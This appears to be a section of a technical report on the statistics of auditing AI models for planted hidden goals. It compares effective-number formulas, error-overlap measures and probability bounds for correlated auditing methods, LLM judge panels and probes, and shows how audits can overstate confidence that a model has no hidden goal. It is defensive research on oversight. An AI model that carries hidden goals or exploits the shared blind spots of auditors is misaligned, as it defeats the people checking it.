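To fit a hierarchical model, auditors need planted goals, several method families and a prior for every level. A common shortcut summarises all the dependence in one number, the number of independent looks that would be equivalent to the correlated ones. An auditor could then use this effective number as n in the independent formula, M = (1 − p)ⁿ. But the best-known way to calculate it comes from survey sampling and applies to averages, so it can give a badly wrong value for the chance that every look misses.

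### The variance of an average

Pollsters who interview ten people in one village learn less about a country than if they had picked ten people at random, because neighbours tend to have similar views. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard correction for this in a 1965 textbook, and the same algebra applies to correlated looks.

Score each look 1 if it misses a goal that is present and 0 if it finds it. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρσ², where ρ is the miss correlation. The variance of the sum of n scores is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

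Var(average) = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent looks has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the *variance-based effective number*. The term in square brackets is called the design effect. Medical researchers use it to plan trials that assign whole clinics rather than single patients to a treatment. They work out how many patients an ordinary trial would need and multiply that number by the design effect (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*).

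The formula also works well for *AuditBench*. The default agent's average success rate of 35.5% comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models. With a miss correlation of at least 0.12, the design effect is at least 2.8, so the 896 runs are equivalent to at most about 320 independent ones. If the 56 models are a sample from a larger population, the margin of error on the 35.5% is at least 5 percentage points, rather than the 3 points that 896 independent runs would give.

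As the number of looks n grows, the effective number m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation ρ of 0.12, sixteen looks at one model count as 5.7 independent looks, and no number of looks can count as more than about 8.

### Unequal correlations

If some pairs of looks are more strongly correlated than others, the formula still holds for a plain average when ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs and the looks are equally reliable. A second version works from the whole table of correlations. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, divide the total variation into separate patterns, and the largest, λmax, measures the strongest pattern that the looks share. The effective number is then

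n / λmax

When all the correlations are equal, λmax is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the two versions agree. Otherwise, n/λmax is never larger than the effective number calculated from the mean correlation.

Another eigenvalue formula, the participation ratio, looks similar but measures something else:

(Σλ)² / Σλ² = n / [1 + (n − 1)q]

Here q is the mean of the squared correlations. *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) uses the participation ratio to count the independent patterns in weather maps. Squaring a correlation of 0.06 gives 0.0036, so weak correlations barely reduce the participation ratio. For sixteen looks with ρ = 0.06, it is 15.2, compared with 8.4 from the Kish formula.

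Researchers sometimes describe both results as a number of independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports a participation ratio of 2.86 for 17 models that answer questions about images, or "fewer than ∼3 independent voters". But the strongest pattern accounts for 58% of the variation in the models' errors, so n/λmax is only 1.7.

Estimating a participation ratio also takes a lot of data. Bretherton and colleagues show that the estimate is about half the true value when there are as many independent observations as patterns. In an audit, the planted goals are the observations, so the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* would be too few to count the independent patterns among a dozen tools.

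### A number based on misses

None of these formulas refers to the event that matters for a claim of absence, which is that every look misses. The *miss-based effective number* starts from that event. It is the number of independent looks, each with the same average detection probability p, that would have the same all-miss probability. Solving (1 − p)ᵐ = M for m gives

m = ln M / ln(1 − p)

Like the variance-based number, this one equals n when the looks are independent and 1 when they completely repeat one another. Between these extremes, either number can be larger. The table compares the two for the models in the running example.

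| Misses in 16 looks | Variance-based number | M it implies | True M | Miss-based number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 16 |
| Beta, ρ = 0.06 | 8.4 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 10.6 |
| Shared state, ρ = 0.06 | 8.4 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 5.3 |
| Beta, ρ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| Complete repetition | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |

The miss-based number only expresses M in a more familiar unit. An auditor has to know M to calculate it, so it cannot replace an estimate of M.

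Geneticists already define an effective number in this way. A genome scan tests hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with a disease, and researchers want to know how likely it is that none of the tests gives a false positive. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (2008), Dudbridge and Gusnanto randomly divided healthy people into "cases" and "controls" 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-value each time. By this measure, 359,491 correlated markers behaved like 227,838 independent ones. A quicker estimate from eigenvalues, which works well for detecting subgroups in a population, gave 33,279. Dudbridge and Gusnanto were not surprised by the gap, since the effective number depends on the type of analysis and the significance threshold.

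Borrowing a formula from genetics would therefore be risky. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews four eigenvalue formulas for the effective number of tests. With rare exceptions, all four give the full number of tests when the tests are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated, but they disagree in between. For sixteen looks with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, they give 9, 11.4, 12.3 and 16. In the running example, even the lowest of these would put the probability of a hidden goal at 0.5%, while the beta model with the same correlation gives 6.4%. Geneticists designed the formulas for false alarms, which are rare in any single test, whereas a single look misses a hidden goal 65% of the time.

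### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the Kish formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families. Developers use such panels to grade other models' output, hoping the majority will be right where a single judge is wrong. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

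The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, or 32.5% on average. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391, so the effective number is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The version based on λmax gives 2.16. Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Other results fit this low number. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges who made the same kinds of errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Kohli allowed the simulated judges to do worse on pairs that people disagreed about, but this explained only 7% of the gap between the simulated and actual majorities.

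The effective number was also stable. It stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, and it fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step. It was between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other sets of questions. By contrast, ten labels drawn from the human annotators of the original questions were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones.

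All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Multiplying their nine error rates predicts 0.04 such pairs, so independence fails completely. But the effective number of 2.18 does not predict the right figure either:

0.325²·¹⁸ ≈ 8.6%

The observed rate of 5.1% corresponds to a miss-based number of about 2.6, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 2.9 from sampling error alone. An auditor who used the variance-based number here would overstate the chance that everyone fails by a factor of 1.7.

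The formula's estimate is too low here partly because a correlation also reflects the pairs that every judge gets right. There were 290 such pairs, ten times as many as independence predicts. Matching this count would take an effective number of 3.2. The nine judges are therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent ones for their average, 2.6 for their shared errors and 3.2 for their shared successes.

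The results for Bugaud's 17 image models differ from the prediction in the same direction, and by a larger margin. Their average error rate was about 21%, so an effective number of 1.7 implies that all 17 would fail together on about 7% of questions. They did so on 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the scoring gave partial credit.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, argue that an effective number is meaningful only once someone specifies what it should match. On questions of the kind Kohli used, their panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.97 independent votes by the Kish formula. The panel reproduced the spread of human answers as closely as 2.30 human annotators would. Its participation ratio, which they used to measure the diversity of its errors, was 4.24. They also construct a panel of four judges whose participation ratio rises by 14% while its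 error rises by 25%.

All these results concern errors on questions, not missed goals, so 0.391 is not a sound estimate of the correlation between misses in an audit. Of the 51 pairs that every judge on Kohli's panel got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and some of the judges' answers may have been defensible. Whether an auditor has found a planted goal is usually less open to dispute. Kohli's judges also all read the same text, whereas an investigating agent chooses its own questions. The formula can still misjudge shared failures in an audit, for the same arithmetic reason.

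For *AuditBench*, suppose again that the 47 models without separately reported rates all have the same detection probability. The correlation of 0.12 then comes almost entirely from the four Animal Welfare models, which the agent identified in 94% of runs. These models make the results more variable without making the agent any more likely to miss a hard goal. The Kish formula's variance-based number of 5.7 implies an M of 0.08 after sixteen looks, which would leave a 2.0% probability of a hidden goal. Averaging the models' own all-miss probabilities instead gives an M of about 0.009, which corresponds to a miss-based number of nearly 11 and leaves a 0.2% probability of a hidden goal.

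### When the formula is too optimistic

The error is more dangerous in the other direction. In the shared-state example, one goal in ten is undetectable and the miss correlation is about 0.06. For sixteen looks, the Kish formula gives

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.06) ≈ 8.4

and 0.65 to the power of 8.4 is 0.026. The true M is 0.100, almost four times as high. An auditor who relied on the formula would report a 0.7% probability that the goal is present, when the correct figure is 2.4%.

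More looks make the error worse. The formula's effective number rises towards 1/ρ, or about 16.7, and the implied M falls to about 0.0007. The true M stays at 0.1, so the formula understates it by a factor of more than 130. The limit of 1/ρ comes from the variance of the average and does not depend on the share of undetectable goals. The miss-based number is 5.3 after sixteen looks and stays there however many more are added.

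A small blind spot is especially easy to overlook because it produces little correlation. If 2% of goals are undetectable and the average detection probability is 0.35, the miss correlation is only 0.011. Under the Kish formula, sixteen looks are then equivalent to 13.7 independent ones, which puts M, the probability that every look misses, at 0.003. The true value is 0.021. A correlation close to zero can therefore give auditors false confidence, particularly if they plan many looks.

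*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 67 language models tested on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The paper compares this rate with the predictions of statistical models fitted to how often pairs of language models failed together. A model with one common correlation predicts 2.1%, and one with a separate correlation for every pair predicts 2.3%. A third, which allows for more clustering of joint failures, predicts 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but all three predictions fall below it. The paper attributes the excess to a "common-mode" component, a set of problems on which all the language models fail together. This is the same as the shared-state model.

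These predictions do not use the Kish formula, but they too rely on correlations between pairs, which do not determine M for more than two looks.

### Looks grouped in families

Suppose that an audit uses f method families with k looks each. Let ρw be the correlation between two looks within a family and ρb the correlation, usually lower, between looks from different families. Each look shares a family with k − 1 others and is in a different family from k(f − 1) others, so the variance-based number becomes

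m = fk / [1 + (k − 1)ρw + k(f − 1)ρb]

Rutterford and colleagues give the same design effect for trials with three levels, such as repeated measurements on patients within clinics.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, provide a worked case from Amazon, where language models check whether a product's description supports a claim such as "colour: silver". They combined seven model families with three prompts each, making 21 judges. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which gives

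21 / (1 + 2 × 0.53 + 18 × 0.34) ≈ 2.6

With one prompt per family, the seven judges would already count as 2.3 independent judges. Unlimited prompts would raise the number only to 2.7, and unlimited families to 2.9. The formula also correctly predicts which of two three-judge panels is better. Three judges from different families count as 1.8 independent judges, and three prompts for one family count as 1.5. In the test, the majority was right 91.8% of the time with three families and 89.9% with one.

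But a shared developer is a poor guide to which methods belong in one family. In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for judges from different developers, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

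The next table applies the grouped formula to the earlier hierarchical example, in which 2% of goals are undetectable by any family and each family misses 10% of the rest. In that example, ρw is about 0.072 and ρb is about 0.011.

| Arrangement of 16 looks | Variance-based number | Probability of a goal it implies | Miss-based number | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with one family | 7.7 | 0.90% | 5.0 | 2.9% |
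| 8 with each of two | 10.0 | 0.33% | 7.9 | 0.82% |
| 4 with each of four | 11.9 | 0.15% | 8.8 | 0.55% |

The formula ranks the three designs correctly, so it can help auditors decide how to divide their looks, but the probabilities it implies are too low by factors of 2.5 to 3.7.

### Which number to report

The variance-based number is safe to use for questions about averages, such as how precisely a benchmark measures a tool's success rate. As an estimate of M, it is fairly harmless for a few looks. In the shared-state example with ρ = 0.06, it slightly overstates M for up to four looks and starts to understate it at five. It also gives a cautious estimate when detectability varies smoothly, as in the beta examples above, or when the correlation comes mainly from goals that are very easy to find. But auditors who know only the correlation cannot tell whether either condition holds. They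 should not put the variance-based number into Bayes' rule for a long series of looks with one method family, where an undetectable share matters most.

A better approach is to estimate M directly from planted goals, using the same number of looks as in the real audit. Suppose auditors take sixteen looks at each of 100 distinct planted goals, and ten goals go undetected in all sixteen. M is then about 0.10, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18. At a detection probability of 0.35 per look, the sixteen looks are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, with a range of 4 to 7. This method doesn't require estimating a correlation, but the result still depends on how well the planted goals represent natural ones.

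A report that gives a miss-based number should also state M, p and the number of looks. The number alone is a weak guide to the strength of an audit, because it is measured in looks of a particular quality. An M of 0.10 corresponds to 5.3 independent looks when p is 0.35 but 22 when p is 0.10. Auditors also cannot apply the number to a longer audit. In the shared-state example, it is 3.5 after four looks and 5.0 after eight, then barely rises.

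## Error-correlation measures from ensemble learning

An all-miss probability measured with one method applies only to that method. Auditors who use two methods also need to know how often both miss the same goal. Ensemble learning, the branch of machine learning that combines the answers of several classifiers, has many measures of how much two classifiers' errors overlap. The simplest, a count of the cases both get wrong, is also the most useful for a claim that a hidden goal is absent.

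### Five measures on one table

Suppose that methods A and B each take one look at the same 100 planted goals.

| | B finds the goal | B misses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the goal | 20 | 20 |
| A misses the goal | 10 | 50 |

Method A misses 60 goals and method B misses 70, so independent methods would both miss 42. In fact they both miss 50.

A third method, C, finds 60 of the goals. A and C both find 36, A alone finds 4, C alone finds 24, and both miss 36. The next table compares the two pairs. The cells of each pair's table, read row by row, give the number of goals that both methods find (a), that only one finds (b and c), and that both miss (d). Their total is n.

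| Measure | Calculation | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, φ | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Disagreement | (b + c) / n | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Double fault | d / n | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The first measure, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. Over planted goals, it equals the miss correlation ρ. Q always has the same sign as φ and is at least as far from zero. Q is 1 whenever b or c is zero, for example when C finds every goal that A finds, no matter how many others C finds. With only a dozen planted goals, b or c can easily be zero by chance, so a Q of 1 means little.

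Disagreement is the share of goals that exactly one method finds. Kappa compares the methods' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A and B agree on 70 goals. Independent methods with the same miss rates would agree on 54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35. Double fault is the share of goals that both methods miss.

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) collects ten measures, including these. It traces Q to a 1900 paper by Yule, disagreement to work by Skalak and Ho in the 1990s, and double fault to Giacinto and Roli, who used it in 2001 to pick the least related classifiers from a pool. Kappa comes from studies of whether human raters agree.

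### The measure that a claim of absence needs

C is a better partner for A than B is, because A and C together miss 36% of the goals, while A and B together miss half. With a prior of 20%, one failed look with each method lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 8.3% for A and C and to 11.1% for A and B. The first four measures rank B above C because B's misses are less correlated with A's and the two methods disagree more often. Only double fault ranks the pairs correctly, because for two looks it is the all-miss probability M.

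The other four measures are also symmetric, meaning that swapping hits and misses does not change them. If A and B both found 50 goals and both missed 20, φ, Q, disagreement and kappa would stay the same, but the probability of a hidden goal after two misses would be 4.8% instead of 11.1%.

Ensemble researchers, by contrast, usually combine classifiers by majority vote, so they want to know whether diversity makes the vote more accurate. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how well the ten measures predict this. In simulations where all classifiers were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent, every measure had a rank correlation above 0.93 with the gain from voting. They then listed every pattern of results for three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects, without requiring the pairs to be equally dependent. The correlation fell to about 0.5 for nine of the measures.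 In one of these patterns, the classifiers' errors were negatively correlated, but the majority was right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each classifier alone.

On real data the link was weaker still. Across 14,700 teams of three classifiers that diagnosed breast cancer, no measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain from voting, and double fault's was only 0.18. In further experiments with nine classifiers, double fault was one of the two measures most closely correlated with majority-vote accuracy, at up to 0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva also found that, of ten measures, only double fault and one other had a reasonable correlation with majority voting. They were not surprised, since both measures depend indirectly on accuracy.

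Kuncheva and Whitaker treat this dependence as a reason for caution because they want a diversity measure to capture something other than accuracy. But an auditor needs only one confirmed finding to reveal a goal, and so wants a low rate of joint misses, whether it comes from accurate methods or from different ones.

### Counting only cases where a goal is present

Tests of auditing methods often include ordinary models without a planted goal to measure false alarms, but these models don't belong in the table. Suppose A and B also examine 100 clean models and correctly report nothing on all of them. Adding these to the 20 cases that both methods got right raises φ from 0.36 to 0.66 and lowers double fault from 0.50 to 0.25, although the methods miss the same goals as before. Using 0.25 as M would lower the calculated probability of a hidden goal from the correct 11.1% to 5.9%.

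Adding 100 planted goals that both methods always find would change the table in the same way. The lower M would be correct only for a population in which half of the hidden goals are that easy to find.

Errors on good and bad items can also have different correlations. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the two correlations separately. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Approving a bad item corresponds to a miss. If an item passes only when every judge approves it, all the judges must miss for a bad item to pass. The chance of that depends on the error correlation for bad items but not on the one for good items.

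For pairs of open-weight models from different developers, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but the two values could differ considerably for individual pairs. An auditor who measured a pair's correlation on good cases could therefore misjudge how strongly its misses are correlated. If an audit follows up every alarm, good cases produce no errors, so errors can be correlated only on cases with a hidden goal.

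These are correlations between the latent scores in a probit-normal model, not between the misses themselves, so they are higher than φ. A latent correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a φ of about 0.41 if both judges miss half the bad items, and about 0.32 if both miss a tenth.

### Splitting joint misses into accuracy and correlation

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two methods. The definition of a correlation then gives

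joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the rate that independent methods would have, and the second is the excess due to correlation. The terms are 0.42 and 0.08 for A and B, and 0.24 and 0.12 for A and C. The excess is larger for A and C, but C misses so many fewer goals than B that the total is lower.

The formula also works for blind spots if m is the share of goals that a method family cannot find however often it searches. Suppose each of two families is blind to 10% of goals. The table gives the share of goals that neither family can find, and the limits that a 20% prior probability of a hidden goal approaches as repeated searches with both families find nothing.

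| φ between the blind spots | Goals that neither family can find | Lowest probability that the goal is present | Ceiling on the probability of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.92% | 99.08% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

With a φ of 1, the second family adds nothing. The auditor needs a φ under about 0.34 to bring the probability of a goal below 1%. In the earlier hierarchical example, where a common cause hides 2% of goals from every family, φ between two families' blind spots is 0.15.

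The correlation matters more when the miss rates are low. If φ is 0.3 and both methods have a miss rate of 0.65, the rate for a single look in the running example, the correlation term accounts for 14% of the joint misses, compared with 73% if both miss rates are 0.10. Two methods that seem nearly independent in single looks can therefore still share most of the blind spots that remain after many looks.

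Even at these low rates, improving the methods can help more than making them more varied. If both families' blind spots are halved to 5% and φ stays at 0.3, the share that neither can find falls from 3.7% to 1.7%. If φ is halved instead, that share falls only to 2.4%.

Two behaviours in *AuditBench* show how much the joint miss rate can depend on which runs are paired. On Defer-To-Users and Animal Welfare together, the agent missed 40% of the time in default runs, which lack Petri's summaries, and 39% of the time in runs with them. But under the same assumptions as in the earlier comparison, φ is 0.47 between two default runs and −0.04 between a default run and a run with Petri. Both runs miss 27% of the time in the first pairing and 14.5% in the second. Two behaviours are far too few to estimate φ for the whole benchmark.

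Estimating joint blindness takes many planted goals, because joint misses are rare when the methods are good. If each family is blind to 10% of goals, a test on 14 goals would show no joint blind spot 87% of the time if φ is 0, 59% of the time if it is 0.3, and 23% of the time even if it is 1. Finding no joint blind spot would therefore hardly distinguish the three cases. With 100 goals, the probabilities fall to 37%, 2% and practically zero.

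### Two models judging the same claims

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this decomposition to study what happens when one language model checks another. They tested 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims, including simple factual statements, popular misconceptions and film reviews. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that two models both accept, which is double fault calculated over false claims only.

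They measured each model's verdict in two ways. The first was the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The second was the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell true claims from false ones. They built one kind of probe from the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and another by logistic regression.

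Many models tended to say yes, and at the usual threshold both outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. For a fair comparison with the probes, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that outputs and probes accepted claims equally often.

| Share of false claims | Text outputs | Probes based on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Both models accept the claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
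| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the independent part. The probes made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were about as correlated as those in the outputs (0.28 compared with 0.25). Logistic probes reduced false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8%, but their mistakes were clearly more correlated than those in the outputs. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims, while the models gave their text answers without any. Probes halved false agreement on popular misconceptions but made no real difference on simple factual statements.

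Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between the errors of the first kind of probe from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with logistic probes it was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

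The effect is small partly because of the error rates. An independent part of 5.4% means that each probe wrongly accepted roughly 23% of false claims, and at that rate accuracy matters a lot. For two methods that each miss 10% of goals, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, about a fifth. That is still modest, but with a 20% prior it would lower the probability of a hidden goal from just above 1% to 0.8%.

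### What contradictions reveal without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, and it is a lower limit on false agreement.

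The floor does not include a *shared flip*, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent and look the same as if both models were right. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one too. The floor is 6%, which leaves out the other four shared errors. On the datasets that allowed such pairs, the floor covered 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text outputs after the threshold adjustment, and 5% to 77% of those in probes. If a model has learned to answer opposites consistently, its floor is close to zero whatever its real error rate.

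An auditor could use the same check on tools that answer questions, for example by asking two activation oracles whether a model has a hidden goal and, separately, whether it is free of hidden goals. If both oracles say yes to both questions, neither is reliable on that model. But if both consistently answer that there is no hidden goal, they may be right or may share a flip, and an auditor would need to rely on this result to claim that the model has no hidden goal. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, such answers cannot determine the rate of shared flips. The only available upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. For the typical pair, that rate was above 50% on every dataset, far higher than the actual rate of false agreement.

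They also tried to pick out the false claims among those that both models accept. A detector trained on both models' activations did no better than one trained on a single model's. Logistic probes trained only to recognise truth did better than either. The detector lost much of its accuracy on datasets absent from its training, and in some cases it ranked true claims as more suspicious than false ones. These results are a reason to develop a stronger auditing method before trying to predict where two weak ones fail together.

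### How far judging a claim resembles finding a goal

Gorbett and colleagues compared the outputs of two models, or the probes of two models. An auditor usually applies two methods to the same model, one based on conversation and one based on activations. Gorbett and colleagues did not measure the correlation between two such methods, so the similar values they found for outputs and probes do not show that the two kinds of method share blind spots.

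A judge also has the claim in front of it, while an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* gives an idea of how much this can matter by comparing results on 79 difficult science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, at least one model was right on every question. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Part of the difference in joint failures is luck, since in a large group some model will usually guess the right option. But an auditor cannot count on lucky guesses, so joint failure rates from multiple-choice tests probably understate the rates in audits.

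For repeated runs of one method, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. When Li and Hai asked the same model to judge the same item again, the median latent correlation between its errors was 1.00. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found a similar pattern in rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Repeated audits are probably less alike, because an investigating agent chooses new questions in each run.

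Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that the correlation appeared only across questions, because the model was far off on some and close on others. For any one question, the answers of agents in a team varied independently around the model's average answer. Differences in difficulty between goals correlate looks in the same way, so preventing agents from sharing notes would not lower φ.

Some studies of language models distinguish between two models giving the same wrong answer and giving different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber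 and colleagues, 2025) developed a version of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This distinction is a drawback for M, because two investigators who report different wrong goals have both missed the real one. It would be useful to an agent that combines reports, since two investigators who report the same wrong goal could mislead it.

Kim and colleagues measured joint rejection in a simulation where each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% are not necessarily all shared errors.

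As with Kohli's panel, using a second investigating model from another developer is a weak way to obtain independent misses. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were somewhat more likely to share wrong answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on easier questions. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Li and Hai found no clear difference after allowing for the models' abilities. Auditors would do better to test particular pairs of models on planted goals.

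More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers, and Kim and colleagues found it in all three of their datasets. If the trend holds for investigating agents, joint misses will fall more slowly than individual misses as models improve. For example, if two investigators' individual miss rates fall from 30% to 20% while φ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, their joint miss rate falls by about a fifth, from 13.2% to 10.4%. If their misses were independent, it would fall from 9% to 4%.

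## Bounds when the dependence is only partly known

To measure how often several methods miss the same goals, auditors have to test all of them on the same planted goals. Often they have less information, such as a published miss rate for each method. They can still calculate the highest and lowest values of the all-miss probability M that any form of dependence would allow. This range is wide when they know little and narrows as they measure more.

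### Miss rates alone

Suppose that method A misses 30% of hidden goals, method B misses 20%, and nobody has run both on the same goals. If their misses are independent, both miss 6% of goals. But B finds 80% of goals whatever A does, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed 20%. It reaches 20% if A also misses every goal that B misses. At the other extreme, the two methods never miss the same goal. For n looks with miss rates m₁ to mₙ, the limits are

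max(0, m₁ + … + mₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ M ≤ the smallest of m₁ to mₙ

These are called the Fréchet limits, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole had worked out the idea in the 1850s. If the prior probability of a hidden goal is 20%, then after one failed look with each of A and B, we can conclude only that the probability is at most 4.8%. It would be 1.5% if the misses were independent. The upper limit corresponds to a miss correlation of 0.76, the highest possible for two methods with these miss rates.

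The upper limit depends only on the best method, the one with the lowest miss rate. If a developer reports that ten methods found nothing and gives only their separate miss rates, the guarantee is no stronger than if the developer had used only the best one. In the running example, M could be anything from 0 to 0.65. The value 0.65 is the earlier case of complete repetition, which leaves a 14% probability that the goal is present.

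The bounds are more useful when auditors apply them to whole series of looks. If tests on planted goals show that a full series with one method family misses 4% of goals, a series that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal to just under 1%. A further search with another family that also finds nothing cannot raise that probability, however the two families' misses are related.

An auditor may also assume that the misses of A and B are not negatively correlated. This is plausible if some goals are harder than others for both methods to find. Under this assumption, the joint miss rate is at least 6%, and the probability that the goal is present lies between 1.5% and 4.8%.

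### Miss rates for every pair

Knowing how often each pair of methods fails together narrows the range but does not determine M for three or more looks. The table divides the goals into four equally common kinds and shows two ways in which looks A, B and C could each miss half of all goals.

| Kind of goal | Looks that miss it in pattern 1 | Looks that miss it in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | A, B and C | None |
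| Second quarter | A only | A and B |
| Third quarter | B only | A and C |
| Fourth quarter | C only | B and C |

In both patterns, any two looks both miss 25% of the goals, as they would if they were independent. But the share of goals that all three looks miss is 25% in pattern 1, 0% in pattern 2 and 12.5% under full independence. After three misses, the probability that the goal is present is 5.9%, 0% and 3.0%, respectively. The correlation between the misses of any two looks is zero in all three cases, so these correlations cannot be used to tell the cases apart. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein gave one of the earliest examples of this kind.

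Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, describe how to find the exact limits for any number of looks. The calculation lists every possible pattern of hits and misses and treats the probability of each pattern as an unknown. A linear program then finds the highest probability that every look misses, given the measured rates. Sixteen looks give 65,536 patterns and 137 equations, which a computer can handle, but each further look doubles the number of patterns.

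If all the looks have the same miss rate and every pair is independent, Ramachandra and Natarajan's formula gives the highest possible M without a linear program. For sixteen looks with a miss rate of 0.65, that maximum is 0.10, about a hundred times the 0.0010 that full independence would give. Even if every group of three looks were independent, M could be as high as 0.07.

These extreme cases are artificial. To reach 0.10 without any correlation between pairs, all sixteen looks would have to miss 10% of the goals, exactly ten would have to miss each goal in another 70%, and exactly nine would have to miss each goal in the remaining 20%. The looks would have to compensate for one another's misses almost perfectly on nine goals in ten. Separate runs of one agent have no way of doing that. Different tools might compensate somewhat if developers built each one to cover the gaps in the others,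 but hardly this regularly.

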